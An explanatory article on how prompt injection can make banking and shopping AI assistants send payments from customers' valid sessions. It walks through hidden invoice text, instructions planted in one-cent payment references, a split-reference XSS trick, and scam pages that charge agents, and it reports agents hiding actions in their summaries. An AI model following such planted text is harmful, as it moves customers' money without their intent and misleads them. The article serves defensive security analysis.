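# Prompt-injected payments in authenticated sessions: why a customer's login does not establish the customer's intent

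## Logged-in sessions, AI assistants and prompt injection

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model connected to software tools that let it read data and take actions for a person. Some assistants can now reach their users' bank accounts and payment cards. They also read text that strangers wrote, such as invoices, web pages and the reference lines on incoming payments, and a stranger can word that text so that the model follows it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the injected instruction is to pay somebody, the assistant may place the order from inside the customer's own logged-in session, and the bank then receives a payment request with valid credentials. The customer did log in, but the login does not record the customer's intent, meaning whether the customer wanted to pay this payee this amount for this purpose.

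### What happens at login

When a customer logs in, the bank checks a password, a fingerprint or a code from a phone, then ties a period of online activity to that customer's account. This check is called session authentication. Its result has to carry over because a browser or app sends the bank separate requests to show the balance, open the transfer form and submit it, and the bank's server must identify the customer each time. The server could do this by asking for the password at every click, but people would hate that and look for ways around it.

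Right after a customer logs in, the server generates a long random value, called a session token, and sends it to the customer's browser or app, which attaches it to every later request. A browser usually keeps the token in a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores for a site and sends back automatically. When a request arrives, the server uses the token to identify the customer, checks that the token has not expired, and carries out the request.

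*Session Management*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes possession of this secret the basis for continuing a session. The institute wrote the guidelines for government systems, but banking sites use the same mechanism. The secret must be random and at least 64 bits long, which allows at least 18 quintillion values, too many to guess. However, anyone who presents a valid secret can continue the session.

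Because a customer may leave during a session, the guidelines give each session an overall time limit and a shorter inactivity limit, and the customer must log in again when either runs out. But any activity resets the inactivity timer, including a click by software. NIST's guidance is more explicit about access tokens, which are related secrets that let an app, such as a budgeting tool, fetch data on a customer's behalf. A service must not treat the presence of such a token as a sign that the customer is present unless it has other signals. The same caution seems right for a cookie once software can control the browser.

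Cross-site request forgery is an earlier version of this problem. Because browsers attach cookies automatically, a malicious site could once make a visitor's browser send the visitor's bank a request with a genuine token. The standard defence is a second value, which the bank places in its own forms and expects back with every submission. A malicious site cannot read this value and so cannot supply it. The defence does not stop an assistant that fills in the bank's real form, because the value is submitted with the form. Newer schemes that tie a session to one device have the same limit. They stop a thief from using a copied cookie on another machine, but an assistant in the customer's browser is already on the right machine.

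### How an assistant turns text into actions

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its context is the text it takes in at each step. For an assistant, the context typically holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the customer's request, and anything the tools have fetched, such as a web page, a document or a list of transactions. The model cannot move money by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "create transfer" with fields for the payee's account number and the amount. Other software executes the call, using whatever session or credential it holds for the customer. The result goes back into the context, and the model then writes either another tool call or an answer to the customer.

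Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes this loop in Google's browser, where the model uses the page's content to decide on the next action and the browser then performs it on the site. An assistant can make payments this way even if none of its tools mention money. Mint Security, a security firm, built two miniature browser agents to test attacks and gave them only generic tools for filling in forms, clicking and sending web requests. On a bank's transfer page, an agent can make a payment by filling in a form and clicking a button, so an assistant's list of tools is a poor guide to whether it can spend money.

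The weak point is the context, because everything in it, including the customer's words and the stranger's, reaches the model as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from that text. A token here is a fragment of a word, not a session token. Nothing in this process marks one passage as an instruction and another as material to work on.

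Other systems have had the same problem and solved it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried switch commands on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases have a similar solution for SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname. With parameterised queries, the programmer sets the command in advance and the database engine never treats the contents of the field as part of it.

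Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to prioritize its user's instructions, or run a filter that looks for suspicious wording. These measures make attacks harder, but they all teach the model, or a second model, a distinction that its design does not enforce. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

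Better labelling would not remove a further difficulty, which is that customers often *want* the assistant to act on a document's contents. "Pay this invoice" roughly means "send the stated amount to the named account". A model that ignored everything in the invoice would be safe but useless, so the model has to judge from the wording which parts to accept and which to refuse.

Prompt injection is text written by a third party that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. This definition describes the *indirect* form, in which the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the text where the assistant will come across it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. Hiding the line is easy because software that extracts text for a model may pick up characters that no human reader would notice.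 *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 survey by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found live web pages with instructions shrunk to zero size or kept off the screen by styling. Some of these instructions were meant to trigger payments.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the tools the model can use. A model that only screens CVs can be made to approve a bad candidate. When a model has tools, David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to those tools.

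### Where the assistant sits

A bank can build the assistant into its own app, as Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, did in March 2026. Customers who opt in can type or speak a request and the assistant will carry out banking tasks, from setting up savings goals to organising bill payments, according to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026). Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) describes a business version that can be told to put aside 20% of last month's earnings for tax. It works out the sum from the account history and moves the money into a separate pot. Starling runs both the assistant and the payment system, and it can decide which actions the customer must confirm. Revolut, another app-based bank, requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, before its assistant performs any action the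 bank classes as sensitive, according to Revolut's *Ask, and AIR makes it happen* (2026).

An assistant can also work from outside the bank, in a browser or an online service that uses the customer's login. Google's Gemini does this in Chrome through a feature called auto browse. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the feature can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user has signed in. It also says Gemini may hand control back to the user for the last step of a financial transaction, but might complete a purchase without permission by mistake. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* says software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer to the bank.

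The browser may run in the cloud instead of on the customer's own computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser that, since August 2026, can use sites that require a login. The customer types the password into a secure form, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the password goes straight to the browser without passing through the model. This is a sensible precaution against password leaks, but it matters less for payments, because the session token authenticates requests after login. Notebookcheck points out that the session then stays open on a computer at OpenAI.

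Four of the largest US banks now turn away AI agents that customers have given a login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). But Mills (2026) reports in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* that major banks are still finding outside agents in customer accounts.

Shopping services can work without the bank session. The assistant, or a company working with it, holds a payment credential such as a stored card, and the customer's bank learns of the purchase only when the charge arrives. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, lets approved agents make card transactions, and the brokerage Robinhood has launched a credit card for agents. In 2025 Google announced an open standard called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a *shopping agent*, which finds the products, assembles the order and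 makes the purchase, and a *credential provider*, which supplies the means of payment and must verify that this agent may use it. According to the documentation, a new standard is needed because existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

### Ana's two payments

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. Ana has a euro account, and her bank's app includes an assistant that can read documents she uploads, list her transactions and create transfers. Unlike Revolut, her bank requires no further check before a transfer goes out. She has logged in with her fingerprint, and her session is open.

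In the first case, Ana's plumber has sent her a PDF invoice for €480, which she uploads and asks the assistant to pay. Real products already come close to this. Silicon Canals' *bunq upgrades AI assistant* reports that customers of the Dutch bank bunq can upload a document and have the bank's assistant, Finn, fill in the invoice details and set up the payment within seconds. An attacker has tampered with Ana's PDF. The visible text shows the plumber's account number, but hidden white text on the white background gives a different number and presents it as the one to use. The assistant's software extracts both, the model follows the hidden text, and its tool call has the right amount but the attacker's account number. This is a redirected payment, in which the customer asked for a payment but the money went to somebody else.

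Invoice fraud is much older than AI assistants. Usually the criminal changes the account number shown on the invoice, and a careful customer might notice. Ana, however, could read her invoice carefully and still find nothing wrong with it.

In the second case, Ana asks her bank's assistant for a summary of the month's spending. This is an ordinary request; bunq says the question its assistant Finn answers most often is how much the customer spent on groceries this month. Ana's assistant fetches the month's transactions, including the reference each payer typed. One transaction is a one-cent transfer from a stranger. Its reference contains an instruction to send €480 to a specified account. The model reads the instruction along with the other references, follows it, and writes a tool call to create the transfer. This is an unrequested payment because Ana did not ask for any payment.

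Anyone who knows an account number can add text to that account's history by sending a very small transfer with a payment reference. In SEPA, the euro payments system, the reference can hold up to 140 characters of free text, according to the European Association of Corporate Treasurers (EACT). An international account number takes up at most 34 of them, so an attacker can include one and still have room for a short sentence. Euro Banking Association's *B2B remittance data challenges and solutions* (2025) notes that the scheme's rules oblige every party in the chain to pass on the whole text. People have misused payment references to target human readers for years. In 2023 Starling Bank introduced a way to hide them because abusers were using them to send messages to former partners.

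In both cases the bank's payment system receives an instruction to send €480 from Ana's account to a payee she has never paid, in a session she opened herself. If she had hired a new plumber that morning and typed in his details by hand, the instruction would have had the same fields and come from the same valid session.

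## Identity, permission and intent: the argument and its objections

A €480 transfer from Ana's open session to an unfamiliar payee may be going to her new plumber or to an attacker, and the bank can't tell which from her login alone. American Banker reports that Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told a conference that banks must confirm four things when an agent acts: that this is the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. Banks have very little evidence of what the customer meant, though they have plenty about who the customer is.

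### Four questions about one payment

Banks are best at establishing whether they are dealing with the customer. They check this at login with a password, fingerprint or phone code, and can ask for another check if they have doubts later in the session. Thieves can sometimes get past these checks with stolen credentials, but in both of Ana's cases, Ana herself logged in.

It is harder to establish which software is acting. The best evidence would be something only that software holds, such as a secret key it uses to sign its requests. A bank that runs its own assistant can see when the assistant creates a transfer, but an outside agent in the customer's browser may send nothing that identifies it. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told the same conference that he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems would distinguish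 their activity from his own. In *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Faulkner (2026) writes that the banks his company works with cannot reliably tell a customer from the customer's agent. Faulkner runs a fraud-software company, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but Ward was describing a weakness in his own bank.

Permission here means what the bank or developer technically lets the software do, which is different from what "authorised" means in payment law. The evidence of permission is a record of settings, such as a list of tools or a spending limit. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to make a particular call with particular values. Software can check that the payee field holds a properly formed account number, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.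 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents, including one from the payment company Stripe. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were allowed.

The remaining question is whether the customer meant to make this payment. The most direct evidence is an instruction from the customer that specifies the payee and the amount. Ana provides this when she types in an account number and €480 and presses "send". If she tells an assistant to pay an invoice, she states the purpose, but the payee and the amount come from the document. If she asks for a summary of her spending, she has said nothing about paying anyone.

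Permission and intent are easy to confuse because people usually give permission for things they want done. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security in multi-agent systems, distinguishes them when it describes an agent under an attacker's influence: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Both of Ana's payments fit that description.

### From a valid session to an unintended payment

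The argument that a login does not establish intent has four premises:

1. Login shows that someone with the customer's credentials opened the session. Suppose, to give the login its full due, that this was the customer.
2. The session token extends that finding to every later request. NIST describes a session as a link between the service and the *software* the customer is running. Strictly, then, the token identifies a browser or an app, and the bank infers the person.
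3. With an assistant, a model chooses the request. It fills in the payee and the amount, and the customer's own words are only part of the text it works from.
4. A stranger's text can sway that choice.

So a payment the customer never meant can arrive in a valid session.

Nobody disputes how session tokens and tool calls work, so the argument rests mainly on whether strangers' text sways models. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with browser agents whose requests the server treated as coming from a signed-in user. The user asked only for a summary of a page about setting up a billing export. On that page, Hossen had planted a two-sentence note that presented the export as blocked until somebody cleared an "access review". The agents followed a link to the review and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In a second set-up, a planted note led them to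 register an outside web address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the unwanted action went through in all 73 runs. When the page carried a harmless note instead, the agents attempted it in none of 92 runs.

Hossen's agents granted access rather than making payments, and the test server required no further confirmation. Success also depends on the wording and the model. In a side test, a vaguer note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models in the main experiment. Mellafe Zuvic cites a comparison of 27 models in which the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action about 60% of the time on average, against 19% for the flagships, one of which never attempted it. But the argument only requires that a stranger's text sometimes gets an agent to act, and a bank cannot tell from a valid session which model initiated the payment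 or what the model had read.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Most payments in valid sessions are presumably ones the customers wanted, and the token still keeps out people who do not have it. But it cannot separate a wanted payment from an injected one. In terms of probability, evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and here

P(valid session | customer meant the payment) ≈ P(valid session | injected text caused the payment) ≈ 1.

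The two probabilities are about equal, so checking the token leaves the bank's odds between these explanations where they were.

One reply is that Ana showed her intent when she switched on an assistant and let it act, so she chose whatever it does. Some companies have terms consistent with this argument. Customers who use Robinhood's agentic accounts assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker.

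This is partly right, because choosing to delegate is a real choice, and it covers many details the customer never thinks about. If Ana asks for the cheapest morning train to Vienna and the assistant books the 7:40, she can't reasonably complain that she never meant to take that train. It may even be fair to make her bear some of the losses when an assistant goes wrong. But a rule that assigns losses doesn't establish intent, since a company could apply it to a payment that everyone agreed she had not wanted.

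People also delegate specific tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an email assistant the same messages under two different instructions. In one case the user asked for a summary of pending emails, and in the other the user asked the assistant to reply and confirm receipt. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, sent a reply in over 97% of cases when the user had asked for one, and in about half the cases when the user had asked only for a summary. A user who asked for a summary had delegated that task, but not sending replies. In the same way, Ana delegated a summary of her spending, and the assistant made a payment.

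### Confused deputies and forged requests

A more technical reply is that online banking customers have always acted through software. The browser composes their web requests, and nobody requires proof that those requests reflect what the user intended, so on this view an assistant should be treated no differently.

A session never proved intent, even before there were assistants. Banks could usually treat it as proof anyway because a browser handles a payment form by fixed rules and sends the digits the customer types into the payee field. Malware on the customer's computer can change those digits, but an ordinary page of text cannot. With an assistant, the model fills in the payee field based on everything in its context, so an ordinary page of text may be enough to change the payee.

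In computer science, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses one party's authority to do what another party wants. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a separate file, so the company had given it permission to write to the directory that held that file. The same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

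Every check had passed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had "no way of expressing these intents", meaning it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them.

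Ana's assistant is in a similar position, because it acts with the authority of her session but takes the payee from a stranger's text. As Hossen points out about browser agents, nothing checks the payee against that authority at the point of action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as an action effectively initiated by the attacker under the user's authority.

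The parallel is not exact, though. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, as one where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. Its example is an employee with no access to the personnel database who asks the company's assistant for everyone's salary. Neither of Ana's payments fits this definition, because she is allowed to send €480 from her own account. The stranger is not allowed to do so, but appears in the request only as the payee, so a bank that compared the assistant's permissions with Ana's would find nothing wrong.

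Capabilities would prevent one of her two bad payments. If the assistant held only a capability to read her transactions while it summarised them, the instruction in the one-cent transfer could not cause a payment. The invoice payment is harder to prevent, because someone must give the assistant a capability to pay a particular account, and the account number comes from the invoice. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. They relate this to information-flow integrity, roughly the rule that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. An assistant that takes the account number from an invoice breaks that rule even when the invoice is genuine.

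David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, reporting on the article, says the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself, which has no internal barrier between Ana's words and a stranger's, but the ordinary software that executes its tool calls can still enforce limits.

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send the bank a request with a genuine session token. This is a confused deputy attack on the browser. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* describes the browser as the user's deputy, which an attacker can trick into sending requests that violate the user's intention. In a banking example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, the malicious page contains a hidden copy of the bank's transfer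 form, with the attacker as recipient, and submits it as soon as the page loads.

Zeller and Felten (2008) found in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* that a malicious page could make the browser of a customer of ING Direct, an American savings bank, open a new account in the customer's name, add the attacker as a payee and transfer money out. The bank's confirmation steps gave no protection because the malicious page could also imitate the request sent by a click on "confirm". The bank fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Zeller and Felten traced the problem to logins that identify the browser behind a request without showing whether its user wanted the request made.

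They recommended an anti-forgery token, the second value in the bank's own forms that a malicious page cannot read. In their version, the site also stores this value in a cookie and accepts a form only if the two copies match. According to MDN, browsers can also send the server a separate header showing whether a request came from another site.

These defences establish which site a request came from. That was enough against forgery, because the person filling in the form on the bank's own page was normally the customer. Once the bank had ruled out other sites, it could reasonably infer that the customer had chosen the payment.

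With an assistant, that inference no longer works. The request comes from the bank's own page, with the right anti-forgery token and the right header. The assistant is a legitimate sender that the customer has let into the session, so there is no forgery to detect. It picked up the stranger's instructions earlier, from another page or a PDF. Browsers stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but an assistant can read a page on one site and then act on another. If the assistant is part of the bank's own app, it may not use a web form.

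### The questions applied to five cases

Three more invented cases help show how much depends on intent. In a *steered purchase*, Ana asks an approved shopping agent for running shoes under €120, and text planted in a product listing leads the agent to pick a particular seller. In a *model error*, she asks her bank's assistant to send her sister €48 and it sends €480, with no attacker present. In the last case, a caller posing as the bank's fraud team persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account, and she tells the assistant to send the money there. In every case, Ana has proved who she is and the bank recognises the software.

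| Case | Is this the customer? | Does the bank recognise the software? | May it act? | Did the customer mean this payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payment | Yes | Yes | Yes, it may create transfers | The amount and purpose, but not the payee |
| Unrequested payment | Yes | Yes | Yes, it may create transfers | No |
| Steered purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes, the price is within her limit | She wanted shoes, but the choice of seller is in doubt |
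| Model error | Yes | Yes | Yes, it may create transfers | The payee, but not the amount |
| Deceived customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, it may create transfers | Yes, because of a lie |

A stricter login or a better way to recognise agents would change nothing here. Whether a transfer is permitted depends on how narrowly the bank defines the assistant's permission. If the assistant may create transfers in general, all four bank transfers are permitted, but if it may do only what the current task requires, the unrequested payment is not. Permission from Ana for one payee and one amount would come close to a record of her intent.

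The model error matters because it involves no attack, so a filter that caught every injected instruction would still let the extra zero through. At the conference, American Banker's editor-in-chief, Chana Schoenberger, raised a different error, in which an agent reports that it has bought a plane ticket and the customer learns at the airport that there is no ticket. AP2's documentation also treats mistakes like these as a problem of intent, namely how a merchant can be sure that a request reflects what the user wanted.

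The deceived customer presents the opposite problem. Ana meant to send this sum to this account, so her payment would pass a perfect test of intent, and she would still lose her savings. Banks call this authorised push-payment fraud. Faulkner expects the use of AI agents to lead to the same arguments about who should bear the loss.

An injection can also deceive the user. In some of Hossen's runs, the service checked each approval against the user's task and refused the unwanted ones, but the agents' final reports often passed the attacker's request on to the user. In 49 of 53 such runs on the access review, the report listed approving the request as a next step. A user who trusts the report will then approve it personally.

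The steered purchase is the least clear case. Ana wanted shoes and got them at a price she had accepted. Advertisers often steer human shoppers, and we do not usually call those purchases unintended. But Ana had asked the agent to choose for her, presumably by price and quality, and whoever wrote the listing got it to choose on some other basis. Whether she meant this purchase depends on how much of the choice she had left to the agent, and she may never have thought about that.

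Broad instructions make this worse. Suppose Ana tells the assistant "handle my bills" and goes on holiday. She has no particular payee or amount in mind, so a wrong payment may not seem to contradict her intent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that users typically delegate in casual, ambiguous language. For instructions like Ana's, it is too strict to require that she had each payment in mind. There may be no answer to whether she intended some payments, such as one to settle a final demand from a gym she thinks she left in March.

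However, a vague instruction can still rule things out. A payment to a stranger whom Ana owes nothing is not one of her bills, even if it is labelled as one in the payment reference. Hossen's experiment with the web address was a similar case. The user had told the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, so registering an address was the kind of thing the user wanted, but the user had not chosen to send the account's billing events to an attacker.

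For a broad instruction, the bank has to check whether a payment falls within limits the customer set. Ana might limit the assistant to companies she already pays, at no more than €200 each. AP2 lets customers sign limits of roughly this kind, called open mandates. Ana's limits would stop a €480 transfer to a stranger. They might not stop a payment for a fake €90 charge on an account she really has with a shop, because the bank can't tell from her instruction whether she owes the money.

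Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can supply a false statement that would make the action proper if it were true, and a policy that rejects all such statements will also reject true ones, such as a notice from a plumber who really has changed banks.

Hossen's defence has this drawback because the service refuses any web address that the user's own task does not state. The task "complete any pending setup tasks" therefore authorises no address, legitimate or malicious. With the defence in place, the service rejected the unwanted request in all 70 runs, but a user with a legitimate guide would have to restate the task with the address in it. Under the same rule, Ana would have to list her payees before she left, which is part of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

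## How an injected instruction becomes a payment

A stranger plants text that asks for a payment from Ana's account, and the assistant's software fetches it. The model reads the text and writes a tool call. Other software then sends the order to the bank under Ana's session, and the bank carries it out. The attack needs all of these steps, so a defence that blocks any one of them stops the payment.

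### From planted text to a transfer

Planting the text is easiest with the spending summary, because the attacker needs only Ana's account number and one cent to transfer. Her bank can hardly refuse every tiny transfer, since some are genuine, and the SEPA rules require it to pass on the reference in full. The invoice takes more work, because the attacker has to get a doctored PDF to Ana just when she expects a bill, perhaps by breaking into the plumber's email. Better security on the plumber's mailbox would prevent such a break-in, but neither Ana nor her bank can arrange it.

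Next, the assistant's software fetches the text and adds it to the model's context. A simple way to block the instruction in the one-cent transfer at this step is to leave out the references that other people typed, so that it would not reach the model. A monthly summary needs dates, amounts and shop names, but it can mostly do without those references. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) recommends that banks, as a general rule, keep fields the task does not need out of the context. The rule has limits, because merchant names are also text from outside, and a question like "what did my sister pay me for?" can't be answered without the reference.

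The invoice is different because the assistant needs the account number in it. But the software could give the model a picture of the page instead of the extracted text, so that the model, like Ana, couldn't see white letters on a white background. The attacker would then have to change the visible number, which Ana might notice.

A filter or the model's training may still block the instruction, though neither is reliable. If the model follows it, the model writes a "create transfer" call with the attacker's account number and an amount of €480. Withholding the transfer tool would have prevented this during the spending summary. Paying the invoice requires the tool, however, and only the account number in the call is wrong. Software could compare that number with the one Ana used before, but only if she has already paid this plumber.

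The software that executes the call then attaches Ana's session token and sends the request to the bank. A shopping agent works in much the same way, with the model writing the order and other software supplying the stored card. This step is the developer's last chance to intervene, and a good one, because it runs in ordinary code and the wording of an invoice cannot make that code skip a rule. The code could show Ana the payee and wait for her fingerprint, or refuse any payee she has not approved, but Ana's bank has built in no such check.

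Finally, the bank's payment system checks that the session is valid, that the account holds €480 and that the transfer is within Ana's limits. It may also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. That would catch the redirected payment if the tool call still gave the plumber's name, but an attacker who expected the check could also put a different name in the hidden text. Fraud software might flag a €480 payment to a new payee, but such payments are common, and in this case the bank sends the transfer.

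Ana could still find out quickly if the assistant reported the transfer to her, but an injection can also shape the assistant's reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, then leaves it out of the summary. Ana might likewise get a good summary of her spending and discover the transfer weeks later.

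### Two attacks through banks' own assistants

Vissers and Van hamme of Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tried the tiny-transfer attack on the assistant of the Dutch bank bunq. In a controlled demonstration, they sent an account two cents with an instruction in the transaction description. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, it displayed a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again.

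Vissers and Van hamme did not demonstrate a transfer. To take money, an attacker would still have needed the customer to respond to the message, and then a way to use whatever the customer gave away. But the message appeared inside the bank's app, where customers have been taught to expect genuine messages, and the assistant could have added details from real transactions to make it more convincing. So withholding the transfer tool stops the assistant from making a payment itself, but an attacker can still use the assistant to trick the customer into giving away what the attacker needs to make one. Blue41 advises banks to restrict an assistant's ability to create links or ask for credentials, which would make this deception harder.

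The assistant already had safeguards against injection, and they caught a crude attempt with high confidence. Vissers and Van hamme got past them with text that resembled ordinary transaction data. A filter that examines one description at a time has little evidence of an attack when the description looks normal and becomes harmful only in combination with the customer's question and the assistant's other data. The researchers published the case in April 2026, after confirming with bunq that its changes had fixed the problem. They conclude that banks need runtime monitoring, which their company sells, but their evidence about the safeguards doesn't depend on that.

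A second case came closer to a payment. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in the chatbot of the bank where the security firm has its business account. The bank's website displayed the chatbot's replies as web content, so a customer's browser could run any code they contained. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets code to run inside a trusted site's page. Banks have defended against it for decades by converting any code in outside text into harmless characters before displaying it, but this bank had not done so consistently for the chatbot.

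Within two minutes of using the chatbot, the researcher found the flaw by asking it to add a payee whose "name" contained code. At that point, the researcher could only attack themselves. To reach another customer, the code had to be in something the chatbot would read. The first version used a PDF with white text on a white background, like Ana's invoice. The attack began when the customer uploaded the file and asked the chatbot to add the payee.

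The second version used payment references. SEPA's character rules forbid the angle brackets that web code needs, so a reference alone would be very unlikely to work as an attack on an ordinary web page. The researchers wrote the code with stand-ins for the forbidden characters and split it between two one-cent transfers. The chatbot then joined the pieces and restored the characters, which got around the SEPA restriction.

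Code that runs in the bank's own page no longer depends on the model. The browser attaches the session token to the code's requests, as it does for the customer's own clicks, and the code can read the anti-forgery value that the bank uses to reject requests from other sites. It can therefore call the bank's systems directly, including functions that the developer never gave the assistant. In the demonstration, the code fetched the account holder's email address and sent information to an outside server. Positive Security says that only multi-factor authentication, a further identity check such as a code from a phone, would have stopped an attacker from emptying the account.

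The researchers did not attempt a payment in the demonstration, so they did not test that last barrier. They also wanted to avoid sending many suspicious transfers through a live banking system, so in the video of the payment-reference attack, the customer's own request repeats some of the instructions. The video is therefore weaker evidence than the PDF version that a stranger's text is enough by itself.

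The firm reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank at first classed it as something customers could only do to themselves. It fixed the flaw on 15 July, about two and a half hours after acknowledging the report, and a retest found that the site now seemed to convert code in every reply. The fix could be quick because XSS has a known and complete remedy. The same change would not have stopped an injected instruction that used a tool the assistant was supposed to have.

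### Websites that charge agents

Researchers were behind both bank cases, but Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes live websites whose makers apparently wanted agents to pay them. One site posed as documentation for a software package. Its makers had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would likely find it. Off-screen text and a block of data meant for search engines both presented the error as a missing licence key that the developer could buy for $3. The site offered a choice of card checkout or a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake key.

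The user asked for help with code and did not request this payment, but it looks like an expense of the job. An agent told to solve the problem has some reason to pay, and a $3 charge with a software-like description may not attract much attention on a card statement.

The security company Zscaler built its own agent, gave it tools for browsing and paying, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was at risk. The standing instructions told the agent to decide for itself which tools to use, and Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the worst case. The missing limit may not matter much for this scam, because a cap low enough to stop a $3 purchase would make most agents useless for shopping. A requirement to ask before paying a new merchant would have been more relevant.

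It is unknown whether the site ever earned anything from an agent. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options. Zscaler also traced ten code repositories from the same attacker, with links to similar sites.

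Zscaler also found a fake site for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented it as the official site. One model accepted the fake when given the page among other sources, and another did when given the page alone. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. This result gives some support for checking a payee against a known good record, where one exists.

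Unit 42, which has found hidden payment instructions on live pages, rates such pages by the attacker's goal because defenders have little information about which attacks work. Reports from banks have the same limitation. Mills reports that some US banks have seen agents take actions that seemed independent of the customer's instructions, but describes no injection or loss. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

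There seems to be no public report of a bank customer losing money to an injected instruction, which is mildly reassuring. Most people do not yet let an assistant pay for things, and criminals have easier methods. But such a loss might not be recognised. Ana would see an unfamiliar payee, her bank would see a valid session, and both might attribute the loss to ordinary fraud or a mistake. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent.

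### How AgentDojo tests a banking assistant

There are no confirmed losses to count, so the best evidence about how often models follow a stranger's text comes from tests. The standard test in academic research is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces for agents, including an online bank. The bank has 11 tools for jobs such as making transfers and reading statements. It has 16 tasks that a customer might set and 9 goals that an attacker might have. One customer task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

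The test combines every customer task with every attacker goal, which gives 16 × 9 = 144 banking cases. In each case, the software places the attacker's text somewhere the agent will look while doing the customer's task, such as the bill. After the agent runs, an ordinary program checks the simulated bank to see whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too.

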